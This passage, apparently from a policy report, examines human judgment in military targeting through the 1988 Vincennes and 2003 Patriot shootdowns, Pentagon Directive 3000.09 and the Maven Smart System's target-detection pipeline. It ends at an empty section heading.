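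The Navy's investigation supports a narrower claim. Aegis measured the aircraft's height, speed and course correctly and recorded the right transponder code. But Adm. William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the Department of Defense report that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People had to do that. The code didn't prove that the aircraft was civilian, because US forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use every type of code and sometimes follow commercial air routes. The crew didn't overrule Aegis, because it never identified the aircraft as an airliner. Sailors had entered the labels that Rogers saw on his screen, first "unknown-assumed enemy" and then, mistakenly, "F-14".

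The charge of algorithm aversion is also doubtful. The F-14 label came from a reading on the ship's own equipment that the supervisor trusted too much. The air-defence officer never looked at the machine's altitude figure, so he did not reject it in favour of his colleagues'.

The Navy's own file contains conflicting views on how much the altitude error mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the system. Gen. George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this one fact would have settled the question, since a climbing aircraft nine miles away could still attack. If Crowe was right, accurate information might not have saved the airliner. Rogers was entitled to treat the aircraft as hostile until something proved otherwise, and a correct altitude would have been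 evidence but not proof. I find Crist's view somewhat more persuasive, because Fogarty's report calls altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent.

The wrong details also went up the chain of command. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty's findings contradicted all three claims.

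*Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on how the Navy bought the software. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, operators in combat had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, either in their heads or on paper. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the written specification in a single meeting of a few hours. The missing display explains why the altitude error was easy to make, but it does less to explain why an experienced officer relayed an alarming report without glancing at his console.

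### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He recounts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower and more crowded skies, where objects are easier to misidentify. In its first guidance, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode.

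That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too quickly for people to manage each step. After the war, the Army was confident in Patriot, and it then cut training and staffed the crews with less experienced soldiers. Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but by his account the warning had no effect.

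On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the soldiers believed they were defending themselves. *Machine Failing* reports that a British inquiry found the soldiers had about one minute to decide. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a shot at a misidentified track. This probably describes the Tornado, since Patriot was in automatic mode during the later shootdown.

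Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. By then, commanders had begun keeping launchers on standby so that Patriot could not fire until someone had checked the target again.

About a week later this precaution failed. Interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. As soon as a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the shot after launch. Hawley thought that unfair, because the crews had done what the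 Army trained them to do.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, attributed the incidents to a chain of human and machine failures. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of its review, Patriot's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software did not suit the mission. The board also found that the technology for telling friend from foe had performed poorly. This fault had already appeared in exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

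Hawley's inquiry for the Army put more weight on the crews' preparation. A general had asked him how to keep soldiers alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that people can do this reliably. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", even if the crew has the authority to overrule it. Hawley was defending his earlier advice, which the Army had ignored, but a specialist from the Army's investigating team told him that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

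### Opposite errors and the Army-Navy comparison

The Tornado shootdown is the clearest case of automation bias, because the soldiers accepted the machine's wrong classification and fired. On the Vincennes, the machine had the correct altitude, but the crew acted on a wrong one. The F/A-18 case fits neither description well, because the officer seems to have believed the false missile was real but had not decided to shoot at it. Telling crews to trust the machine less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped Rogers, who needed somebody to read the altitude, or the officer in the F/A-18 case, who needed to know which mode the batteries were in.

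Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference to how each service used its system and trained its people. Aegis and Patriot can do much the same things, from suggesting an aircraft's identity to firing without human input. The Army's 2002 manual made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and Army training relied on rote drills. The Navy assigned several sailors to identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and taught them that the equipment might be wrong. On this account, the Army relied more on the machine and the Navy more on people, which made the kind of accident each suffered more likely.

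The explanation is plausible, but it is better documented for the Army than for the Navy. The Navy training manual that the study quotes dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it is weak evidence of what Rogers's crew had learned. Under the manual, sailors must also assume an aircraft is an enemy if time is short and it does not return the correct code. A crew that distrusted its equipment could still be quick to fire if it followed that instruction. The study also notes other research on the Vincennes that points to display design and to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits an existing belief.

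### What changed afterwards

Fogarty recommended letting crews show altitude on the large screens and finding a way to make the transponder query follow the selected aircraft. Crowe suggested adding a sign to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crist had issued the air-defence officer a letter of censure for failing to check his information, but Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice, and nobody was disciplined.

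After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Army increased oversight of each decision to fire. It also began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the system's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was that the Army now accepted that Patriot could be wrong. But the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, which he considered too short for such a complex job.

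### What does not carry over to target lists

The largest difference between the Vincennes shootdown and a planned strike is time. Flight 655 was closing at five or six miles a minute, and Rogers believed he could lose his ship if he waited. Planners who put a building on a target list days ahead can usually wait for another photograph. Crowe's main defence of Rogers was that he could not resolve every ambiguity in the time he had. That defence is much weaker for a planned strike, though it is somewhat stronger if reviewers have thousands of targets to get through.

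ARI, an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills, with exemptions for urgent defensive systems. Extra seconds alone may not help much, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and Rogers, on the Vincennes, also had more than five seconds.

Aegis kept measuring the airliner's altitude, so the Vincennes crew had evidence against their belief on a console in the same room. People who review target lists are worse off in this respect, because a reviewer working from an out-of-date target file may have no such reading to check.

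The software also differs. ARI points out that engineers can trace why a rule-based system like Aegis or Patriot produced a given output, whereas a machine-learning model can fail without warning on scenes unlike its training data, for reasons its designers cannot easily reconstruct. That makes it harder to teach reviewers which outputs to doubt. Even the 1988 tapes were incomplete, though. They preserved what Aegis measured and what many operators did, but investigators could not extract the console actions of Rogers and his senior air-defence officer. The Navy had to rely largely on their memories of what they had looked at before the launch.

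## Pentagon Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons

Nine years after the Patriot shootdowns, the Pentagon adopted a policy on how much a weapon may do by itself. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued it as Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive is an internal order, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

Directive 3000.09 sets a standard for the design of weapons, imposes testing duties and, for some weapons, requires a review by senior officials. It does not require a human in the loop, though people often cite it for that rule. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's revision in 2023, complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders keep referring to this requirement, which "doesn't even exist".

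### From the 2012 text to the 2023 text

Carter's version lasted a decade, with one set of changes in 2017. Its strictest procedure, the full senior review of an autonomous weapon, went unused for most of that time. Before the reissue, Horowitz confirmed to FedScoop for *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had yet triggered it. The services may have had no such weapon to propose, or the review may have deterred them from proposing one.

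Kathleen Hicks, Carter's successor under President Biden, approved a new version that took effect on 25 January 2023. The Department of Defense cited changes in the world and in the department, as well as its requirement to reissue directives periodically. Horowitz called the new version "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023), and Lawfare also found it close in substance to the original. It added a working group to advise the senior reviewers and tied the use of AI in weapons to the department's ethical principles for AI.

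The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out, referred to intervention by a "human operator", while the 2023 definition says only "operator". The glossary defines an operator as a person, so the change doesn't allow a program to supervise a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the verb in the main standard changed from "shall" to "will". This probably matters little, because the 2023 text also uses "will" for its other duties, including testing.

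### The standard of human judgment

In its central sentence, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank that published an annotated copy, confirmed that the revision kept this phrase.

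Strictly read, the sentence is a design requirement that a weapon make judgment possible. Other clauses require whoever authorises or operates the weapon to do so with "appropriate care" and within the law of war and the rules of engagement, and require the services to certify that they have trained operators to exercise the judgment the weapon allows. None of these clauses specifies when the judgment has to happen. An officer could exercise it by approving each shot, or by deciding where to switch a weapon on and for how long.

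The glossary lists 17 terms, among them "operating state" and "state transition matrix", but "appropriate levels of human judgment" isn't one of them.

The directive's most concrete limit on a weapon working alone is that it must complete its attack within a period and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator.

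### Three kinds of weapon

The directive has categories for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and it treats operator-supervised autonomous weapons as a subset of the autonomous ones. A weapon in this subset can select and attack targets without an operator's approval, but a person can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Patriot's automatic mode roughly fits this description.

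The boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons depends on who selects the target, and an operator may select a "specific target group" instead of a single object. The directive's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. In July 2026 Noah Tan argued in Just Security that the Pentagon had not made clear how tightly bounded such a group must be. The directive partly answers this by excluding general classes, such as a particular model of tank, so a drone sent to attack any tank of that model is autonomous.

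In Tan's harder example, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a scout aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones hunt them down one by one, it is unclear whether the drones are still attacking the group that a person selected, and they might find a tank that was never part of it.

Ordinary homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch raise a milder version of the problem. The Pentagon counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the missile's seeker will detect only the selected target. Such a missile could therefore change category without any change to its hardware if a crew fired it into an area where it might find something else.

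### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it fits an exemption. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The examples in the table are invented.

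| Kind of weapon | Example | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | A missile that homes in on a tank the gunner chose | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending a staffed base or crewed vehicle against urgent or mass attacks on it, and aimed only at equipment | A gun that shoots down rockets over a base | No |
| Operator-supervised, defending deployed uncrewed vehicles, and aimed only at equipment | A turret on a robot boat that shoots at drones | No |
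| Autonomous, using only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | A jammer that finds and disables drones | No |
| Any other autonomous weapon | A drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them | Yes, twice |

Before development, the reviewers must verify, among other things, that the design allows appropriate human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and has passed a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they need evidence that the weapon, its controls and the crew's training work together in practice. An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, targets or place of use change substantially. Prototypes count as fielded once forces use them in operations, but experiments and early laboratory research don't need approval.

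The exemptions are broad. Aegis and Patriot seem to fit the one in the second row when they defend a ship or a base against incoming missiles and aircraft, since an aircraft is equipment even with a pilot in it. The systems involved in the 1988 and 2003 shootdowns would therefore probably not need senior review today, although the standard and the testing duties would still apply to them.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles was new in 2023. The drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the change had made it easier to develop an armed robot dog, as long as the robot defends itself against equipment and not people. A fully autonomous weapon that targets people with lethal force needs the review unless the deputy secretary of defense waives it.

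### What the services must test

The testing requirements apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, whether or not they need senior review. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it on new data. After the first operational trials, the services must test later changes to make sure they haven't degraded a safety feature.

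The Department of Defense aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which it says does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Its list of possible causes of failure includes human error and confusing controls, as well as jamming, decoys and coding mistakes. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system does, and must give "transparent feedback on system status". A display that met this requirement might have saved the F/A-18 pilot in 2003 by showing that the Patriot batteries were in automatic mode.

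These duties depend on having people to carry them out. The directive gives much of the oversight to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon office that sets test standards and judges whether weapons meet them. The Pentagon's budget request in 2026 would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Hegseth's January memorandum had already listed testing requirements that slow fielding among the "blockers" to remove.

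### No ban and no approval for each attack

Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the 2012 version. The policy allows an autonomous weapon that targets people if the reviewers approve it and its use complies with the law of war. As of mid-2026, Tan knew of no report that US forces had fielded a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but he also found no official statement that they hadn't.

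Adm. Cooper promised more than Directive 3000.09 requires when he said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. His promise may accurately describe what his command does, but a later commander could drop it and use an approved autonomous weapon without violating the directive.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior reviewers may ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. The waiver clause sets no time limit and requires no public notice. It covers only the review, so the weapon must still meet the human-judgment standard and the testing requirements, but no senior official outside the service has to verify that it does.

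Human Rights Watch urged the Pentagon to limit such waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also noted that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, not the Central Intelligence Agency, which has been actively involved in using armed drones. The call for transparency has had little success. A department spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on any particular weapon's review, so outsiders generally can't tell which weapons have passed, failed or skipped the process.

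### Software that only recommends targets

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or "systems that are not weapon systems". The last exclusion matters most for software used to plan strikes. A program that sorts intelligence and proposes buildings to attack does not release a weapon, so on the ordinary reading none of the duties described above applies to it.

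The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that find potential targets, point them out to the operator and rank the ones already selected. ATLAS, the Army's aiming system for tanks, does much of this, and the Army accepted that the directive covered it. A program at a headquarters may do the same work for hundreds of targets, but oddly, because it isn't part of a weapon, the directive doesn't require its makers to show that its display is easy to understand or that its data sources are open to audit.

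The Pentagon's dictionary, to which the directive refers, defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and people needed to make them self-sufficient. Under that definition, someone could argue that targeting software is related equipment, and therefore part of the weapon system, once a missile can't usefully fly without it. The argument is weaker for a general database that supplies data to many weapons and also serves logistics staff.

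The directive still covers the missile itself, but this adds less protection than it seems to. The missile counts as semi-autonomous if an operator keeps control over the decision to select the target. The glossary defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target" or a specific group of targets for engagement. When software identifies a building and a person approves it, the person has kept control of the decision, at least formally. The directive leaves open how much the person must know or examine before the approval counts as a selection.

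Other rules fill part of the gap. The law of war applies to a strike whether a person or a machine proposed it, and so do the usual steps of validation, legal advice and collateral-damage estimates. The ethical principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020 apply to its AI in general, and require staff to remain responsible for the AI they use, understand it well enough for their role, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. In December 2023 the Pentagon also set department-wide rules on reducing civilian harm (Myers, 2023, *Pentagon revamps how it prevents, handles collateral damage in strikes*). Cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team have made rules like these harder to apply.

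President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), applies directly to software of this kind. It requires testing of all AI that national security agencies adopt and defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor and correct a system. It also orders a new policy on governing such AI and rescinds the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject, along with its accompanying guidance. These provisions are not equivalent to the check in Directive 3000.09, which requires named officials to verify, before a system is fielded, that its users can exercise judgment over the use of force.

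CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after Trump's memorandum, proposes closing the gap by treating the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. The rules would then apply to the software that now does much of the selecting. This would also be expensive because such software changes often, and the Pentagon would have to decide which updates need new tests. It would also have to distinguish a program that ranks targets from a spreadsheet that an analyst sorts by priority.

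### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In the same memorandum, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so some of the 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

Trump's instructions could support a stricter or a looser directive. The update has to account for rapid advances in AI, respect the chain of command and fit a policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". That policy also calls for reliable and controllable AI. In the memorandum, Trump criticises foreign competitors for using AI with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", but he does not tell Hegseth to keep or drop the standard of human judgment.

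Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, worried about the speed of the rewrite. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked what would offset the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. One of his six questions was how the new version would prevent autonomous or AI-enabled systems from hitting US troops. The Patriot cases suggest that this is a reasonable question. A Senate committee voted in June to put the existing standard and review into law.

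It is also unclear whether the deputy secretary has waived the review for any weapon in 2026, since the Pentagon has no duty to announce a waiver. Hegseth has pressed for faster approvals. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in a 5 November memo on counter-drone weapons, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request as a "risk of inaction". He also wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. Vincent's account mentions neither Directive 3000.09 nor a waiver, and the memo still provides for legal reviews. Many of these weapons may not need a waiver, because supervised systems that defend bases against drones may already be exempt from the review.

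### Judgment, control or command

US officials defend the looseness of "appropriate" as deliberate. In a 2016 statement to the United Nations, which Tan cites, the US mission explained that the right level of judgment changes with the setting. This reasoning fits missile defence well. A Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile can't study each interception, so people have to exercise most of their judgment earlier, when they choose the mode and the area to defend. A planned strike on a building may allow days of study. A single rule for both would either leave the Patriot crew defenceless or demand very little of the people planning the strike.

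Human Rights Watch objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level of human judgment is appropriate or who decides. The objection about who decides is only partly right, because the reviewers decide for a weapon that goes to senior review and the military service decides for an exempt one. The objection about the level is harder to answer. Officials can justify a flexible standard by citing missile defence and then apply it loosely to a planned strike, and nobody outside the Pentagon can show that they have broken it.

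The main rival to the directive's standard is meaningful human control, which is judged by the information, time and power a person has. Maj. DiNapoli argued for it in a 2026 article. In September 2025, 42 states backed it in a joint statement at UN talks on autonomous weapons, according to The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website. Among America's allies, Britain refers to "appropriate human oversight" in its military AI policy, although its wider doctrine also mentions meaningful human control. NATO uses "appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is close to the American phrase. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reported that states were still sharply divided when they met in Geneva in March 2026.

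Tan considers meaningful human control just as ambiguous as the American standard of "appropriate" human judgment, and the word "meaningful" is indeed no clearer. But once its supporters specify the information, time and power a human must have, an investigator at least knows what to ask about.

A paper published in 2026 proposes "meaningful human command" instead. Command usually refers to the officer who sets the mission, gives the orders and is responsible for the result, and that officer may be far from the screen where someone approves a strike. A standard based on command would therefore cover how a commander organised the whole operation, including the rules for using software.

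### One mislabelled building

A hypothetical case shows where these standards differ. An operator at a headquarters sees one building on a screen. The coordinates are exact, the satellite image is a week old, and the display works as designed. The building is labeled "militia radio workshop", which was true when an analyst entered it three years ago, but a bakery has since replaced the workshop. The roof looks the same, and the label is undated. The operator has four minutes to decide, sees nothing wrong and approves a strike, and a guided missile hits the bakery.

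The strike probably complies with Directive 3000.09. The missile was semi-autonomous and had passed its tests, and it went where a trained operator, who was free to refuse, sent it. What went wrong is hard to describe in the directive's terms. The missile performed as intended, so there was no "failure". An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that the operator did not intend to target. The operator intended to hit this building but did not intend to hit a bakery, so the definition can be read either way. The law of war applies separately, and a lawyer would ask whether the operator and the staff had taken feasible precautions to check the target.

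The directive requires designers to use data sources that are transparent to "relevant personnel" and that those people can audit, which might have helped. If the display counted as part of the weapon, and the operator as relevant personnel, the operator should have been able to find out where the label came from and how old it was. But the display is a headquarters program, so the directive probably doesn't cover it.

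Whether the strike meets the standard of meaningful human control depends on what "enough information" means. If it means a reasonable amount, the strike passes again, because the operator had a location, a recent image and a label. If it means enough to avoid the error, the strike fails, but so would every honest mistake by a careful officer with a full file. A more workable test is whether the operator could have discovered the problem with reasonable effort. This operator could not have, because the screen showed no date to arouse suspicion and four minutes left little time to call anyone. The strike therefore fails this test, and the designers could use the reasons to decide what to fix, starting with the missing date.

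The command standard applies to the commander rather than the operator. If it requires only that a properly authorised officer ordered the operation and accepts responsibility, the strike meets it. Holding the officer accountable afterwards may matter to the families of the dead, but it doesn't prevent the strike. A more demanding version would require the commander to have set a limit on the age of labels, assigned someone to recheck old ones and given operators permission to wait. This has an advantage over a standard that covers only the person approving the strike, because an operator with four minutes can't hire analysts or change the rules on old data.

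Better definitions would change the result only if they brought the software under the directive and imposed the right requirements on it. If the Pentagon followed CSIS and treated the targeting program as a weapon system, but classed it as semi-autonomous because a person still approves each target, the program would need testing but no senior review. Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, senior reviewers check, among other conditions, that there is a system for monitoring changes in "data inputs" that could contribute to failures. That clause is the closest to the bakery problem, but it would not apply to the program. Even if it did, somebody would still have to compare old labels with newer evidence, and the 2023 text does not specify how often.

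## The Maven Smart System and the work of choosing targets

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main headquarters software for proposing targets, and Directive 3000.09 probably doesn't cover software of this kind. More than 100,000 people were using Maven by September 2026, twice as many as in January, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Maven finds possible targets in imagery, puts them on a map with other intelligence, suggests which unit could attack them and sends the attack request to someone who can approve it. Most of the information this person sees about the targets can therefore come from Maven.

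### From drone video to targeting software

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it was filming far more than it could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, has written a history of the project, and much of what the public knows about Maven comes from her interviews.

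The project's first chief was Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence colonel who had struggled with poor software in Afghanistan. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts that one of Cukor's colleagues paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a certain object appeared. This impressed Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, who approved the project that April and wanted it in the field by the end of the year.

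The first models went to Somalia, where special operators disconnected them. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that the software assessed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered as it found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. A contractor later persuaded the operators to try again. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen.

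Google supplied some of the early models, and Cukor hoped it would also build the display, a sort of Google Earth for war. After thousands of employees protested in 2018, the company decided not to renew its contract. Cukor turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software he had used in Afghanistan, and its prototype became the Maven Smart System. The wider programme is still called Project Maven and includes image-recognition models from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The Maven Smart System is the platform that displays the models' output alongside other data. A wrong label on the screen might therefore come from one company's model, another company's software or an old government database.

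The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice, began testing Maven for targeting in 2020. In 2022 it used the system to help Ukraine find Russian forces. The Americans called the locations they shared "points of interest" to avoid the legal consequences of supplying targets. They shared 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest day.

A five-year contract in May 2024 extended the system to thousands of users at five of the military's major commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). NATO bought a version in 2025, and Poland signed for one in November 2026 (Adamowski, 2026, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*). In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record, a formal program with its own place in the budget, by the end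 of the fiscal year on 30 September. Harper, writing eight days before the deadline, does not say whether the Pentagon had done so.

### How a detection becomes a proposed strike

Maven first uses computer vision to find possible targets. Developers train a model on thousands of images in which people have labeled the objects, and the model learns which pixel patterns match each label. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 such images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that when the trained model finds a possible target in live satellite or drone video, a yellow box appears around it on the user's screen. Blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike zones, according to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*, so a clinic missing from the no-strike list would presumably not get one.

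The choice of labels limits what people can learn from a detection. Microsoft at one point found finer categories too hard and reduced its labels to "people and vehicles", Manson told Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. The original aim was to tell men, women and children apart. The difference between a weapon and a shopping basket on someone's shoulder can come down to three pixels, and experienced human screeners could often detect it when the software couldn't. The team also debated whether to mark people with an outline or a solid blob, which could hide whatever they were carrying.

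Models of this kind usually attach a confidence score to each label, for example 0.8 for "truck". Developers or users set a threshold, and the software hides detections that score below it. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also hides more real objects. The score mainly reflects how well the image matches what the model learned, so a high score for "building" does not indicate who is inside. A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right only if tests in similar conditions have shown that labels with that score are right about 80% of the time. CSIS does not mention confidence scores in its account of Maven, so it is unclear whether the officer who approves a strike sees one.

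Next, the platform merges the detections with other information. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including radar, intercepted signals and documents, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown a lot. Analysts used to carry printouts between terminals that could not exchange data. Cukor recalled that they spent 97% of their time collecting information and 3% analysing it. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems by September 2026.

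Merging data makes some mistakes easier to catch, because an analyst can compare a database entry with a fresh image in seconds. It can also make weak evidence look stronger. If a map label, a written summary and a target list all describe a building as a barracks, a reader may count three pieces of evidence even when all three descriptions come from one ten-year-old database entry. An analyst who had to consult separate systems might have noticed where each item came from, though an overworked one might not have checked at all. Manson reports one argument in the software's favour, that Maven tags each piece of data so investigators could trace it to its source after a mistake. The tags would also help before a strike if reviewers could see them on screen and had time to check them.

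Analysts then confirm or reject the labels. CSIS calls this step "quick and straightforward" and says Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives no error rates to support that. According to GZERO Media (2026), an Army artillery targeter told Manson that he began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets came up, with little idea why the machine had flagged them. He may have been right to accept them if the detections were good. But people also learn to stop looking after a string of correct detections, so the clicking alone doesn't show whether he was still checking.

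Once a user selects a target, Maven proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons that could attack it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, users compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Software can calculate these well, and they help users decide how to attack but not whether to. CSIS says the platform can also show where civilians are, which is relevant to whether to attack, but this information is only as reliable as the underlying data.

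Finally, the platform sends the request up the chain of command for approval. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that the platform can tailor each screen to the user's role and security clearance. This protects secrets and lets allies take part. It also means the officer who approves a strike may not see everything the analyst saw, including any reason for doubt. After approval, users can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result.

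Manson's sources counted six points in their decision cycle where a human took part. With Maven, computers replaced people at three of them, and the human became a supervisor at a fourth. Humans kept their role at the other two, and the commander still makes the final decision to strike. Gen. Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps during its work for Ukraine, agreed wholeheartedly with Manson that Maven was a weapons system, and said that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". His opinion doesn't change the scope of Directive 3000.09, but it undercuts the idea that such software is merely an office tool.

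### How accurate the detections are

The public accuracy figures are old and hard to reconcile. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into the first combat trials, the algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Kraus, summarising Manson's book, writes that the early detections were wrong more than half the time, even after operators had begun to find them useful.

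The two figures may measure different things. "Accuracy" can mean the share of real objects that the software finds or the share of its labels that are correct, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In a hypothetical example, a model searches an area containing 100 missile launchers and 10,000 ordinary trucks. It finds 60 of the launchers and mislabels 1% of the trucks as launchers. An analyst who accepts all 160 "launcher" labels will be wrong about 100 of them, even though the model was correct about 99% of the trucks.

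*Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives the best-known comparison between Maven and human analysts. In tests, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. These figures don't measure errors in strikes, because people reviewed the detections and had other intelligence to consult. They also don't measure how well analysts did with Maven's help, which is the relevant figure for human-machine teaming. A model that is less accurate than an analyst may still be useful on footage that no analyst would otherwise have watched.

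Accuracy also depends heavily on location. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan fell to 30% in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. In Ukraine the algorithms had trouble with snow and with tanks that had lost their turrets. The corps gathered new images and had companies retrain the models overnight. A reviewer can therefore learn little from a single accuracy figure for Maven without knowing where the model was trained and where it is now in use.

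Probasco describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. Others switched algorithms off when accuracy dropped. They could do this because they had engineers nearby and could compare the boxes with the images.

These figures predate the Iran war, and the current models are probably better. CSIS says Maven's performance has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no accuracy rate. The Pentagon officials who told Harper's audience about the number of users and targets didn't give one either. One of Maven's contractors tested the software continuously during its development, so the military should have more recent results than the public.

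### Twenty people and 1,000 decisions an hour

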